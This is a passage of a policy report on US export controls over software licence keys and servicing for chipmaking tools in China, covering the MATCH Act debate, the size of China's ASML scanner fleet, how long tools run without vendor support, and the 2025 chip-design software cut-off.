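| A new version that makes a scanner faster | Yes | It is new software, and it may fall under 3D993.d |
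| A key for a dormant feature | Probably | Paragraph (b) does not apply, but the listing covers any item subject to the EAR |

A factory is safest with a perpetual software licence, but it may still need a new key if its server fails, because vendors often tie keys to one machine or server. The new key lets the factory use the software, so the vendor needs an export licence to send it. A factory could reduce this risk by keeping spare hardware or by asking for keys that are not tied to one machine before BIS lists the factory.

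These answers depend heavily on BIS having listed the factory. If BIS had not listed it and the same factory made only older chips, a vendor could renew the factory's key for computational lithography software without an export licence, and could probably sell it the faster scanner software too. A key for ECAD software in 3D992 would still need a licence, because that control applies to everyone in China.

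BIS may still grant a licence where the rule requires one. The factory's entry on the Entity List sets out how BIS will review applications. Unless the entry states otherwise, a company with the Footnote 5 mark can get a case-by-case review if a foreign-made item does the same job without needing a licence under the Footnote 5 provisions. A vendor might therefore have a better chance of renewing a key for a program that has such an equivalent.

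### A clarification or a new control

BIS called paragraph (b) a clarification, and law firms have largely done the same. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that BIS had "clarified controls on certain software keys". Barnes & Thornburg also called it a clarification, but advised companies that provide keys to review their compliance programmes and warned that a renewal may need authorisation even if the first key did not. It highlighted Russia and Belarus, where exporters need a licence for many kinds of software, including some EAR99 programs.

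If BIS was only explaining existing law, a vendor that renewed a listed customer's key without an export licence in 2023 may have committed a violation. If BIS was extending the law, the vendor's duty to get a licence began only on 2 December 2024.

The compliance date gives some support to BIS's description. BIS allowed extra time to comply with the new software entries but not with paragraph (b), which makes sense if the duty already existed. However, the old section covered only access information, and a simple licence file does not fit easily into the EAR's definition of software. BIS could have relied on the broad definition of technology, but it did not explain the earlier duty that way. The change looks like a clarification for keys that contain program code, but more like an extension for files that contain only data.

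### Public comments and later changes

The text is least clear on the points where BIS requested public comment. BIS asked whether the text described software keys effectively, whether it should also address other types of keys and "software access control mechanisms", and how paragraph (b) relates to keys for dormant functionality.

Two trade group submissions from March 2025 did not address these questions. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025) covers both the December and January rules but does not mention keys. The council, which has around 270 member companies, objected to US restrictions on servicing in general. It asked BIS to drop them and to consider new ones only in coordination with allied countries.

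The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also did not mention keys in its March comment on the January 2025 amendments. That comment is weak evidence of what chip companies thought about paragraph (b), because the association had filed a separate comment on the December rule on 28 February.

Both groups wanted BIS to limit 3D992.b, the paragraph on ECAD software for packages with several chips, to software "specially designed" for that purpose. They argued that the current wording could cover general-purpose engineering programs used for consumer electronics. If it did, a vendor of such a program would need an export licence for each renewal in China as well as for the first sale, because a key has the same export control code as its software. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the missing phrase a drafting error. However, in the passage it quoted, BIS promised the phrase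 only for paragraph a of 3D992, so BIS may have left paragraph b broader on purpose.

Renewals also add to the work of checking customers, since a buyer may have been added to the Entity List since the last renewal. In the US-China Business Council's member survey, 75 percent of respondents named due diligence as a main difficulty in complying with export controls. The question covered export controls as a whole, so the result does not show how much of the burden comes from keys.

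The wording of section 734.19 was still the same in late April 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published on 19 November 2026, has since amended part 734, which contains the section. The rule's summary covers Chinese companies' use of AI chips in overseas data centres, exports of those chips to five more countries and the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of worldwide chip controls. The summary includes no change to the treatment of software keys.

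## Three views on cutting off support for tools already in China

Politicians, analysts and toolmakers disagree about whether governments should block new licence keys, software fixes and upgrades, and restrict parts and repairs, to weaken machines that Chinese factories already own. Supporters of a cut-off think continuing support is the only thing sellers still control after delivery. Sceptics expect the factories to manage without that support. Other opponents think a cut-off would backfire by giving customers and knowledge to Chinese toolmakers.

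Most of this argument is about servicing in general, which includes software. The dispute intensified in 2026 over the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would press US allies to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates the market for scanners, has the most at stake.

### Withholding what sellers still control

Supporters of a cut-off point out that Chinese factories bought many of their scanners before the restrictions tightened, so a sales ban does not affect them. Congressmen John Moolenaar and Brian Mast led a group of lawmakers who wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce about this. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools*, the group argued that gaps in the controls are hard to close once equipment is in China, and favoured countrywide restrictions that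 would cover servicing.

The idea is older than the MATCH Act. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive tools they had sold to China before Dutch controls took effect that January.

American toolmakers already work under a ban of this kind. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that US restrictions had led all American companies to halt "on-site and virtual maintenance support" at advanced Chinese factories. Chris McGuire worked on export controls in government before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He testified that companies from allied countries largely face no such limit and still have staff at factories run by Huawei and by SMIC, China's largest contract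 chipmaker. The main proposal is therefore to extend the American restriction to ASML and its Japanese counterpart, Tokyo Electron.

The case for cutting off support rests on how much servicing the machines need. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan wrote that ASML's scanners need maintenance from the company about every six months, and that China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. They attributed the six-month figure to a single unnamed expert.

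McGuire went further and testified that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML's servicing. If servicing continues, he expects China to keep its ability to make 7-nanometre chips, the most advanced it can produce in quantity, for the foreseeable future.

Nie, Dorsey and Egan also think a cut-off would be useful even if Chinese engineers could partly overcome it. China has a limited number of people who understand high-end lithography, and if they have to keep old scanners running, they have less time to develop new ones.

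These claims all concern servicing as a whole. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports more specifically that the bill would leave ASML's machines in China without software updates, maintenance or spare parts.

Supporters of a cut-off have practical reasons to target software. Updates and signed keys normally come only from the vendor, which can stop sending them, whereas spare parts can pass through middlemen and a dismissed engineer can go to work for the customer. If a program's key has an expiry date, the vendor can also cut off the program without visiting the factory or needing the customer's cooperation.

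Software also accounts for part of a scanner's precision. *Lithography*, an earlier ChinaTalk article, explains that many of ASML's improvements in overlay, or layer alignment, came from software, such as new correction algorithms. The article suggests that ASML could throttle a restricted scanner to an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, just outside the US limit of 2.4, so that it could keep selling it in China. Although the suggestion was about preserving sales, it supports the case for using software as a limit, because a vendor that can lower a machine's precision through software can also withhold updates that would improve it. Withholding an update would not, however, reduce the machine's existing precision.

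In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres propose that Washington first ask the Netherlands to stop the servicing of scanners that can make near-frontier chips. If diplomacy fails, they suggest expanding the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made items under US control because US technology, software or tools were used to make them. The expanded rule would restrict the use of American components and software in servicing. Even a Dutch ASML engineer servicing a Dutch scanner in a Chinese factory might then be unable to use an American diagnostic program.

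Supporters also differ on what should trigger the ban. Fedasiuk and Torres would base it on a machine's technical performance, so that a factory could not avoid the ban by staying off the Entity List. The bill would ban both servicing certain machines and supporting any factory run by five Chinese chipmakers, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). A ban based on the machine covers the programs and keys that machine needs, while one based on the customer could also block a key for a chip design program on an ordinary server.

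The bill's Senate sponsors are Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads the House version. His office's announcement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), includes endorsements from McGuire, Fedasiuk and other analysts. Both announcements mention servicing and technical support but not keys or updates. The bill's customer-based part would apply to all items subject to the EAR, presumably including keys and updates.

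Sponsors and analysts also argue that the situation is unfair because American companies gave up this business on the assumption that allies would follow. McGuire cited a congressional investigation that found that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half over the same period. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing in China can bring an allied company as much as 25 percent of its income. The fairness argument is a reason to treat all toolmakers alike, but Washington could also do that by letting American firms resume servicing.

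### How factories might manage without it

Sceptics reply that most of the people who service the tools would stay in China. The ChinaTalk article on the MATCH Act sets out this argument in detail. ASML and Tokyo Electron have offices across China and hire their field engineers there, rather than sending Dutch or Japanese staff to each factory. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the foreign vendors left, the factories could hire the same engineers at higher pay. ASML sends some specialists from abroad for certain jobs, so the local staff would not cover every job.

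Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV scanner's light comes from a laser that wears out, usually supplied by ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk considers the bill too vague to show whether these companies could keep delivering lasers after ASML left, and expects the US administration to enforce no more than the minimum. Even if deliveries stopped, the Chinese company RSLaser might supply a substitute. The industry also has many unauthorised parts makers, some of which work from leaked designs.

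ChinaTalk still expects the bill to have a substantive effect, though not to be a "silver bullet". The article accepts that China lacks a substitute for ASML's scanners and that losing them might cripple its advanced chipmaking for some years. Its argument about local engineers is mainly a reason to doubt that factories would stop suddenly.

Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, make a similar point about software, although they support tougher controls. They call the December 2024 software restrictions "meaningful speed bumps" that are not enough to slow Huawei's ambition. China already has the scanners and a strong software industry, and its engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's older machines. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that Washington should restrict servicing too. A sceptic could argue that Chinese engineers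 who can get around a software control by writing their own tools may also learn to work around a service ban.

None of these writers discusses software keys, and neither do the two trade groups' March 2025 comments to BIS. The argument that controls on keys would achieve little is therefore easier to support by explaining how keys work than by citing a named expert.

Programs under perpetual software licences need no new key, so BIS has no delivery to block. Engineers who have to keep an old version may already know how to avoid its faults, and a factory that expects a ban can prepare before it begins.

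A sceptic would then argue that the controls are hard to enforce. A scanner weighs many tonnes and shipping it leaves a paper trail, but a key may be a file of a few kilobytes that anyone can send in an encrypted message or carry on a memory stick. A company that BIS has not listed could order a key in its own name and let a listed affiliate use the software, or an engineer with access to the vendor's systems could issue one without permission. Customs officers would have little chance of noticing either. The signature and machine identifier in a well-designed key make copying harder, so the argument is stronger for simple licence files than for programs that regularly check in with the vendor.

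Someone who holds this view need not oppose the controls. They might see restricting keys as an easy way to inconvenience Chinese factories, but object to a policy that relied on it to limit advanced chip production.

### Why a cut-off might help China's toolmakers

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push the company's Chinese competitors to build their own tools more quickly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dassen was speaking about sales, but his reasoning also applies to support. A factory that cannot rely on a foreign vendor for repairs or keys has a reason to prefer a Chinese supplier, even one with a worse machine. That supplier then gains revenue and, perhaps more usefully, a factory in which to find and fix its mistakes.

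ASML has a commercial interest in this argument. IO+ reports that the service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and puts the company's total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. But independent researchers have reached a similar view of the controls in general. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that US controls had encouraged China to stockpile foreign equipment and had accelerated its drive for self-reliance, led by Huawei and SMIC. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, describes how Huawei recovered from American restrictions through its own innovation and developed an operating system to replace the software it had lost. That example is closer to licence keys and updates than most, though writing a phone's operating system is a different task from writing software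 for a scanner.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer who reports 30 years' experience in the field, makes a more detailed case against a service ban. If ASML had to abandon its parts and service contracts, its scanners would remain in China, where the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service them and take them apart to learn how each component works. Aishengna could also gain access to the data the machines generate, which the engineer considers even more valuable than the hardware. The article compares the result to flying 350 advanced American bombers into China and leaving them there.

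Dassen fears that Chinese companies will build competitive scanners sooner if they lose access to foreign machines, but the engineer thinks they will progress slowly unless a service ban gives them ASML's technology. The engineer cites the Japanese company Nikon, which cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced factories even though the engineer considers them as good as ASML's. The engineer argues that a good machine is not enough, because the company that controls the specifications for lithography tools also controls who can enter the market. In the engineer's view, continuing to sell China some scanners would keep its factories tied to ASML and leave Chinese start-ups without customers.

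@lithos_graphein therefore rejects the urgency behind the MATCH Act. The engineer argues that the United States gains by waiting, because the chips China can make with its present scanners will become obsolete, while a transfer of ASML's technology would be irreversible. The engineer promises a plan to limit Chinese output through other steps in the chipmaking process while ASML stayed in place.

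The argument depends on ASML leaving. If a government blocked only licence keys and updates, ASML's engineers could still visit the factories, replace parts and keep local competitors away from the machines. This narrower control might avoid much of the harm the engineer describes. It would still encourage factories to look for Chinese software, and a customer whose software had expired might have less reason to honour ASML's restrictions on opening or copying the machine.

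One reply from supporters of a cut-off is that China will replace foreign tools regardless. Nie, Dorsey and Egan write that Beijing has pursued this goal for over a decade and that new restrictions won't change it. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, similarly found that China aimed to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. Neither point rules out that restrictions affect how quickly China replaces these tools.

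The other reply is that continued access also helps China's toolmakers. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that allied and American servicing is speeding up China's work on immersion scanners, and that existing US rules allow a response. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. @lithos_graphein and Chiu both fear a Chinese industry that learns from foreign scanners, but they disagree about whether ASML's presence in the factories prevents or assists that learning.

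### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. Its foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules, and has called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

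This objection would apply even if a cut-off worked as its supporters hope, but it would largely disappear if the Dutch government chose to stop the servicing itself. The Netherlands already restricts exports of some DUV scanners, so its position does not rule out further Dutch controls.

Dutch politicians also make other arguments. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government cited economic risks as well as sovereignty, and Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. In early December, the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported. Parliament argued in its letter that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament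 sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML makes a similar argument. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced that the cabinet would also send a letter, Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reported on 4 December.

The United States and its allies have argued before over who may decide. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk recounts this episode but notes two differences. The United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and a ban would threaten the income of particular companies rather than a whole country's energy supply.

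Several supporters of a cut-off accept part of the Dutch complaint. Fedasiuk and Torres call unilateral action a last resort, and Nie, Dorsey and Egan call it an extreme measure. They would still support it if talks failed, because they consider the security risk more serious than the harm to the alliance.

ASML could also face conflicting orders from Washington and Beijing. IO+ reported that under decrees Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company can face heavy penalties if it breaks a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. A vendor that had promised a Chinese factory several years of keys or updates could therefore be penalized for obeying a US ban.

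### Four questions of fact

Evidence about machines and software cannot settle who should make the decision, but it can help with the rest of the dispute, which turns largely on four questions:

1. How long can installed tools keep making good chips without new keys, updates or other support from the vendor?
2. Can vendors and governments keep keys away from a determined factory, and would they notice if one got through?
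3. Do US controls reach the software and keys that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers supply?
4. Would a cut-off bring forward the day when Chinese tools and software can replace foreign ones, or delay it?

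## How long installed tools work without the vendor's software

By early 2026, Chinese chipmakers had received 343 immersion DUV scanners, according to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which favours banning all further exports of these machines to China. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported that 270 of them were ASML machines able to make 7-nanometre chips. All 270 are NXT:1980i models, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). The fleet also includes 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. The remaining machines, about 45, are less capable.

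CTS counted deliveries since 2012, and it is unclear how many of the better machines still run. The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein gives a similar figure of about 350 scanners in operation, worth over $25 billion. Most of the fleet comes from ASML, which makes 90 percent of the immersion scanners shipped worldwide, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Japan's Nikon is its only established rival.

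### How reliable the count is

More than half of the fleet arrived recently. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025 for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm these estimates, but other figures allow a rough check.

ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had sales data from the toolmakers, found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that 70 percent of them went to China, up from 26 percent in 2022, as SpaceWar reported. That is about 90 scanners, which matches the CTS estimate.

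The 2025 estimate is harder to confirm. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners that year, according to a news report on Euronext, so 89 would again be almost 70 percent of the total. Yet China's share of ASML's overall business fell from 41 to 33 percent. Both figures could be right if ASML's growth came mainly from EUV machines, which it is not allowed to sell to China.

CTS estimated how many scanners could make advanced chips, not how many are used to make them. The Dutch government has allowed ASML to sell the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for making older chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says buyers then stockpile these machines or move them to more advanced production lines, but it does not say how many machines are involved.

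A rough calculation suggests that making advanced logic chips takes only a minority of the fleet. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV must repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. That makes at most about 116 exposures per wafer. An NXT:1980i running nonstop could make 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate, it could process about 10,000 wafers a year, so 58 scanners, a sixth of the fleet, could support a monthly output of 50,000 wafers. This assumes that every exposure uses an immersion scanner, although factories print the coarser layers on simpler machines. Advanced memory chips need immersion scanners too, so the number of scanners in advanced production could be considerably higher.

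### What the vendor's software does after delivery

A scanner drifts out of adjustment as it runs because its lens warms under the light, which shifts the image slightly, and its moving parts wear. To calibrate it, engineers print a test wafer and measure how far each mark landed from its intended position. The software turns these errors into corrections that the machine applies to later wafers. Factory staff can do routine checks, but deeper adjustments may require the vendor's service software.

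The software also helps engineers find faults. A scanner records data from many sensors, and one fault can set off alarms in several parts of the machine. If wafers come out misaligned, the cause might be the wafer stage, a sensor or a change in temperature. Diagnostic software narrows this down by comparing the readings with those from a healthy machine. @lithos_graphein says the scanners generate data that even the factories running them can't see. Without that data, a factory's engineers might have to replace parts one by one until the fault disappeared, which would use up scarce spares.

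Factories also need software to match their scanners to each other. Each lens and wafer stage has its own small pattern of errors, so two layers line up less well if different machines print them. According to WinFuture, the NXT:1980i has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres between machines, compared with ASML's specification of 1.6 nanometres for two layers printed on the same machine. Matching software measures each scanner's error pattern and adjusts the machines so that their errors are more alike. A factory that lost this software could send each wafer back to the same scanner for its most critical layers, but wafers would then queue for one machine while others stood idle.

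Engineers must recalibrate a tool after replacing a part. A new sensor or wafer stage never has exactly the same dimensions as the old one, so they load data about the new part and repeat some of the original set-up. A working spare might therefore be of little use to a factory that could fit it but not calibrate it.

These tasks differ in how soon a factory would need the vendor. A well-adjusted scanner can keep printing with its existing control software, but the factory would need the vendor once the scanner drifts too far or a part fails. How long the factory could manage also depends on what the government blocks. If it blocked only new software, the vendor's engineers could still visit and use the diagnostic programs they already had. If the engineers left too, they would probably take those programs and passwords with them.

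### Service and upgrades as a business

Toolmakers earn a large part of their revenue after delivery. Service and upgrades accounted for €6.5 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion in sales in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that they accounted for €2.8 billion of €9.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research each earned about $6 billion from their service divisions in their 2024 financial years, although both figures include some new equipment for older processes.

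These totals combine software with spare parts, labour and hardware upgrades, so they don't measure how much customers depend on software, but they do give a sense of how much work goes into keeping the machines running. ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in Chinese service revenue. Divided among 343 scanners, that would be about $3 million to $4 million each, roughly a twentieth of the price of a new one. The real figure per scanner is lower, because some of that revenue comes from servicing simpler machines.

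A paid upgrade that made all 343 scanners 5 percent faster would add as much output as about 17 more machines (343 × 0.05). Buying those machines would cost around €1.1 billion at the average price that CTS's figures imply. The gain would be useful only where scanners were limiting the factory's output.

Published speeds for the NXT:1980 series suggest that upgrades could raise output by more than 5 percent. The American Enterprise Institute gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour, a difference of 20 percent. This is the gap between versions of the model, not a measured gain from upgrading a machine in a factory, so it is best treated as an upper limit. If all 270 of China's NXT:1980i scanners could go from the lower speed to the higher one, the gain would equal 54 extra machines. But the institute believes that most of those bought in 2024 were already the fastest version. If all 179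 bought in 2024 and 2025 were, only 91 slower machines remain, and upgrading them would add the output of about 18 machines.

Much of this gain may need new hardware as well as software. ASML is also barred from improving the scanners beyond narrow limits, though it may maintain them. The US control on speed-enhancing software, 3D993.d, covers software that increases speed by 1 percent or more.

Losing maintenance could have as large an effect as losing upgrades. If the scanners were available 90 percent of the time instead of 95, the fleet would lose the output of 18 machines.

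### Fujian Jinhua

Researchers at CSIS have warned against judging export controls by anecdotes without considering what would have happened otherwise. That warning applies strongly to Fujian Jinhua, the best-known example of a Chinese chipmaker that lost its suppliers.

Jinhua was a state-backed company preparing to make DRAM memory chips in south-east China. BIS added it to the Entity List on 30 October 2018 and would normally refuse licences to export anything subject to the EAR to the company. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and stopped supplying equipment, parts and support. Jinhua was still in trial production and reportedly halted it around March 2019, about five months after the listing.

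At the same time, Jinhua also lost the support of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which suspended their cooperation even though Jinhua depended on it for its manufacturing process. On 1 November the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against both companies of stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. UMC later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By then Jinhua had lost years in a market where older products quickly become unprofitable.

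Jinhua's experience mainly shows how vulnerable a factory is before it is finished. Engineers have to install hundreds of machines, adjust them to work together and solve problems that appear only when the first wafers go through. A factory that has made the same chip for three years has done most of this and has its own experienced staff. The support Jinhua lost included software, but also people, parts, machines it still needed and the manufacturing process.

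### YMTC and SMIC

Yangtze Memory (YMTC) was already mass-producing NAND flash, the memory used in phones and solid-state drives, when it lost American support. In October 2022, BIS restricted support for Chinese factories that made NAND with 128 or more layers, which included YMTC's. Within days, Lam Research and KLA, another American toolmaker, withdrew staff stationed at YMTC, suspended support for installed machines and stopped installing new ones. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List that December.

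The market research firm TrendForce predicted that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced NAND by 2024. The company reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff in early 2023, and its expansion slowed, but it kept producing chips. Analysts who took apart consumer drives found its 232-layer chips in late 2022 and again in 2023, and by early 2025 they had found a newer generation with about 270 working layers.

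The earliest of those chips may have come from wafers that YMTC processed before the restrictions. The 2025 chips could not have, so the company must have kept many of its tools working, replaced them, or both. Chinese state investors put in billions of dollars, and domestic toolmakers supplied some replacements. According to SpaceWar's account of the congressional investigation, YMTC was also among the 30 largest customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. That period includes months before the restrictions, but the ranking suggests that YMTC could have accumulated a lot of equipment and spares.

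The effects of the controls are also hard to separate from those of the market. Memory prices fell sharply in late 2022 and 2023, and manufacturers elsewhere cut production too, so YMTC might have slowed its expansion anyway. Makers of advanced NAND rely more on etching and deposition than on very fine lithography, so the case is better evidence about American etch tools than about Dutch scanners.

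SMIC's experience covers a longer period. American toolmakers stopped supporting its advanced factories in October 2022, and ten months later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute expected that China's scanners could print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wanted that year. Huawei's AI chip shipments in 2025 are weaker evidence because, according to the institute, most of the chips contained dies that Huawei had stockpiled from Taiwan's TSMC.

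SMIC's American tools have gone about four years without normal vendor support, and its factories have not stopped. But SMIC could still buy from abroad during that time, and it was among the largest customers of all five toolmakers. Most importantly, ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service their machines at advanced Chinese factories.

Tools can keep producing chips while working less well than before. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around double the rate of comparable TSMC processes, Tom's Hardware reported. By a standard approximation, the share of chips that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the defect density. For a large chip of 6 square centimetres, 43 percent would work at SMIC's rate and 66 percent at half that rate. If poorer maintenance doubled SMIC's rate to 0.28,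 only 19 percent would work, so the factory would lose more than half its useful output even with every machine running at full speed. SMIC's higher defect rate has other likely causes, though, including the many extra steps it needs because it has no EUV scanners.

In all three cases, companies lost access to software along with engineers, parts or new machines, so none shows the effect of losing software alone. The US cut-off of chip design software in 2025 came closer, but it affected design companies, not the tools in a factory.

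### Chinese repairs and upgrades

Several advanced Chinese factories, including some run by SMIC, have improved their ASML scanners without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, says the factories obtained wafer stages, lenses and other optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some parts came from scanners that dealers had dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. A later Tom's Hardware article says that factories have spent two years getting more out of their scanners in this way.

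The factories were trying to improve overlay, stability and speed, but neither article gives measurements of the results. It is also unclear how many machines they upgraded, or whether any failed afterwards.

The reports still weaken the argument that only ASML can calibrate its scanners, because a wafer stage is one of the parts that most clearly needs careful calibration after installation. The independent engineers must have had ASML's service software, written a substitute or managed without either. Any copies could have come with second-hand machines or from former employees, although the articles do not say so. A factory that can replace a stage and restore its accuracy can probably handle many simpler repairs too.

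The supply of salvaged parts is limited by the number of old scanners foreign dealers have to take apart, and demand would rise if every Chinese factory lost ASML's service at once. Some parts may also fit only one version of a machine. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, was more optimistic about China's prospects in a 2023 podcast interview quoted on SemiWiki. He said that Chinese firms were trying to copy every foreign machine in the country, and that spare parts for American tools also fitted the Chinese copies. If so, Chinese parts might fit the American originals. But his main example was an etch tool, which is much simpler than a scanner.

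### Would the scanners stop within a year?

Several sources have predicted that ASML's scanners could stop working or degrade within a year of losing service. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that a ban might make them inoperable the following year. In 2026, ChinaTalk reported that some experts expected all the tools affected by the MATCH Act to become permanently inoperable within a year. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security predicted more cautiously that the scanners would degrade significantly in that time. All of these predictions concern servicing in general.

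There is little evidence for the one-year figure. ChinaTalk does not name its experts. The Center for a New American Security and the American Enterprise Institute both give a six-month service interval, but this is a maintenance schedule, and a machine that misses one or two services does not necessarily stop. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a whole fleet loses ASML's support.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, rejects the prediction. According to *ASML总裁急了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), he said that other companies' teams would take over immediately if ASML stopped its service. He also argued that maintenance and software support give ASML some control over its machines, which it would lose by leaving. Fouquet knows the machines far better than most commentators, but his company would lose a profitable business under a ban. The article suggests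 that Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies could do the repairs. However, Canon does not make immersion scanners, Nikon would have to service a rival's design as an outsider, and Japan might forbid both companies to help.

The size of the fleet is a stronger reason to doubt a sudden stop. If a third of the remaining scanners failed permanently each year, the fleet would shrink from 343 to about 229 after one year, 152 after two and 68 after four. Even 68 would be enough for the 50,000 advanced logic wafers a month in the earlier calculation, provided that the owners gave up most other work and the surviving machines stayed precise. Engineers could also strip the failed scanners for parts, which would slow the decline.

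China could not move machines around so easily in practice. The scanners belong to competing companies, and many make memory or older chips that Chinese industry also needs. A scanner also has to be set up again after a move, which is when the factory would most need the vendor's calibration software. Parts that wear out at a predictable rate, such as those in the laser, could run short across the fleet at about the same time. If they did and China had no substitutes, the decline would be much faster than a third a year.

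A full service ban would therefore probably reduce the number of good chips well before it stopped most of the scanners. The damage could be serious within a year, especially on the most precise layers, but a complete shutdown in that time is unlikely, given the experience of YMTC and SMIC and the reports of independent repairs. The evidence is weakest for scanners, because ASML has never left China.

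Blocking only software would have a smaller effect at first, because the scanners would keep running on their current control software and ASML's engineers could still service them on site. The initial effect would be larger if the control software depended on a key that ASML had to renew, but none of the people predicting a shutdown within a year mentions such a key.

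## Whether keys can be withheld and breaches caught

Even if a factory depends on an expiring key, controlling it works only if the vendor refuses to renew it and the factory cannot get a working one elsewhere. Vendors of chip design software (ECAD) have shown that they can stop supplying all of China within days. It is much harder for the US government to notice when a banned customer buys keys under another name or runs software with counterfeit ones. Most of the public evidence comes from ECAD, because its vendors have sued over counterfeit keys and reported their dealings with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to investors. Toolmakers have disclosed little about their keys.

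### The cut-off of May to July 2025

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three main ECAD suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence of the US and Siemens of Germany. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), citing Cadence's public filing, Cadence now needed an export licence to supply ECAD software in 3D991, or related technology in 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user elsewhere. BIS reportedly said there was an unacceptable risk that the products would end up in military use.

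Entry 3D991 covers ordinary design software, which most Chinese companies can normally buy without an export licence. The letters therefore affected far more customers than the ECAD paragraphs in the December 2024 rule.

The BIS letter to Siemens is dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after publishing its quarterly results, and that day suspended its forecasts for the next quarter and the full year (Synopsys, 2025). In an internal letter that Reuters reported on 30 May, Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders.

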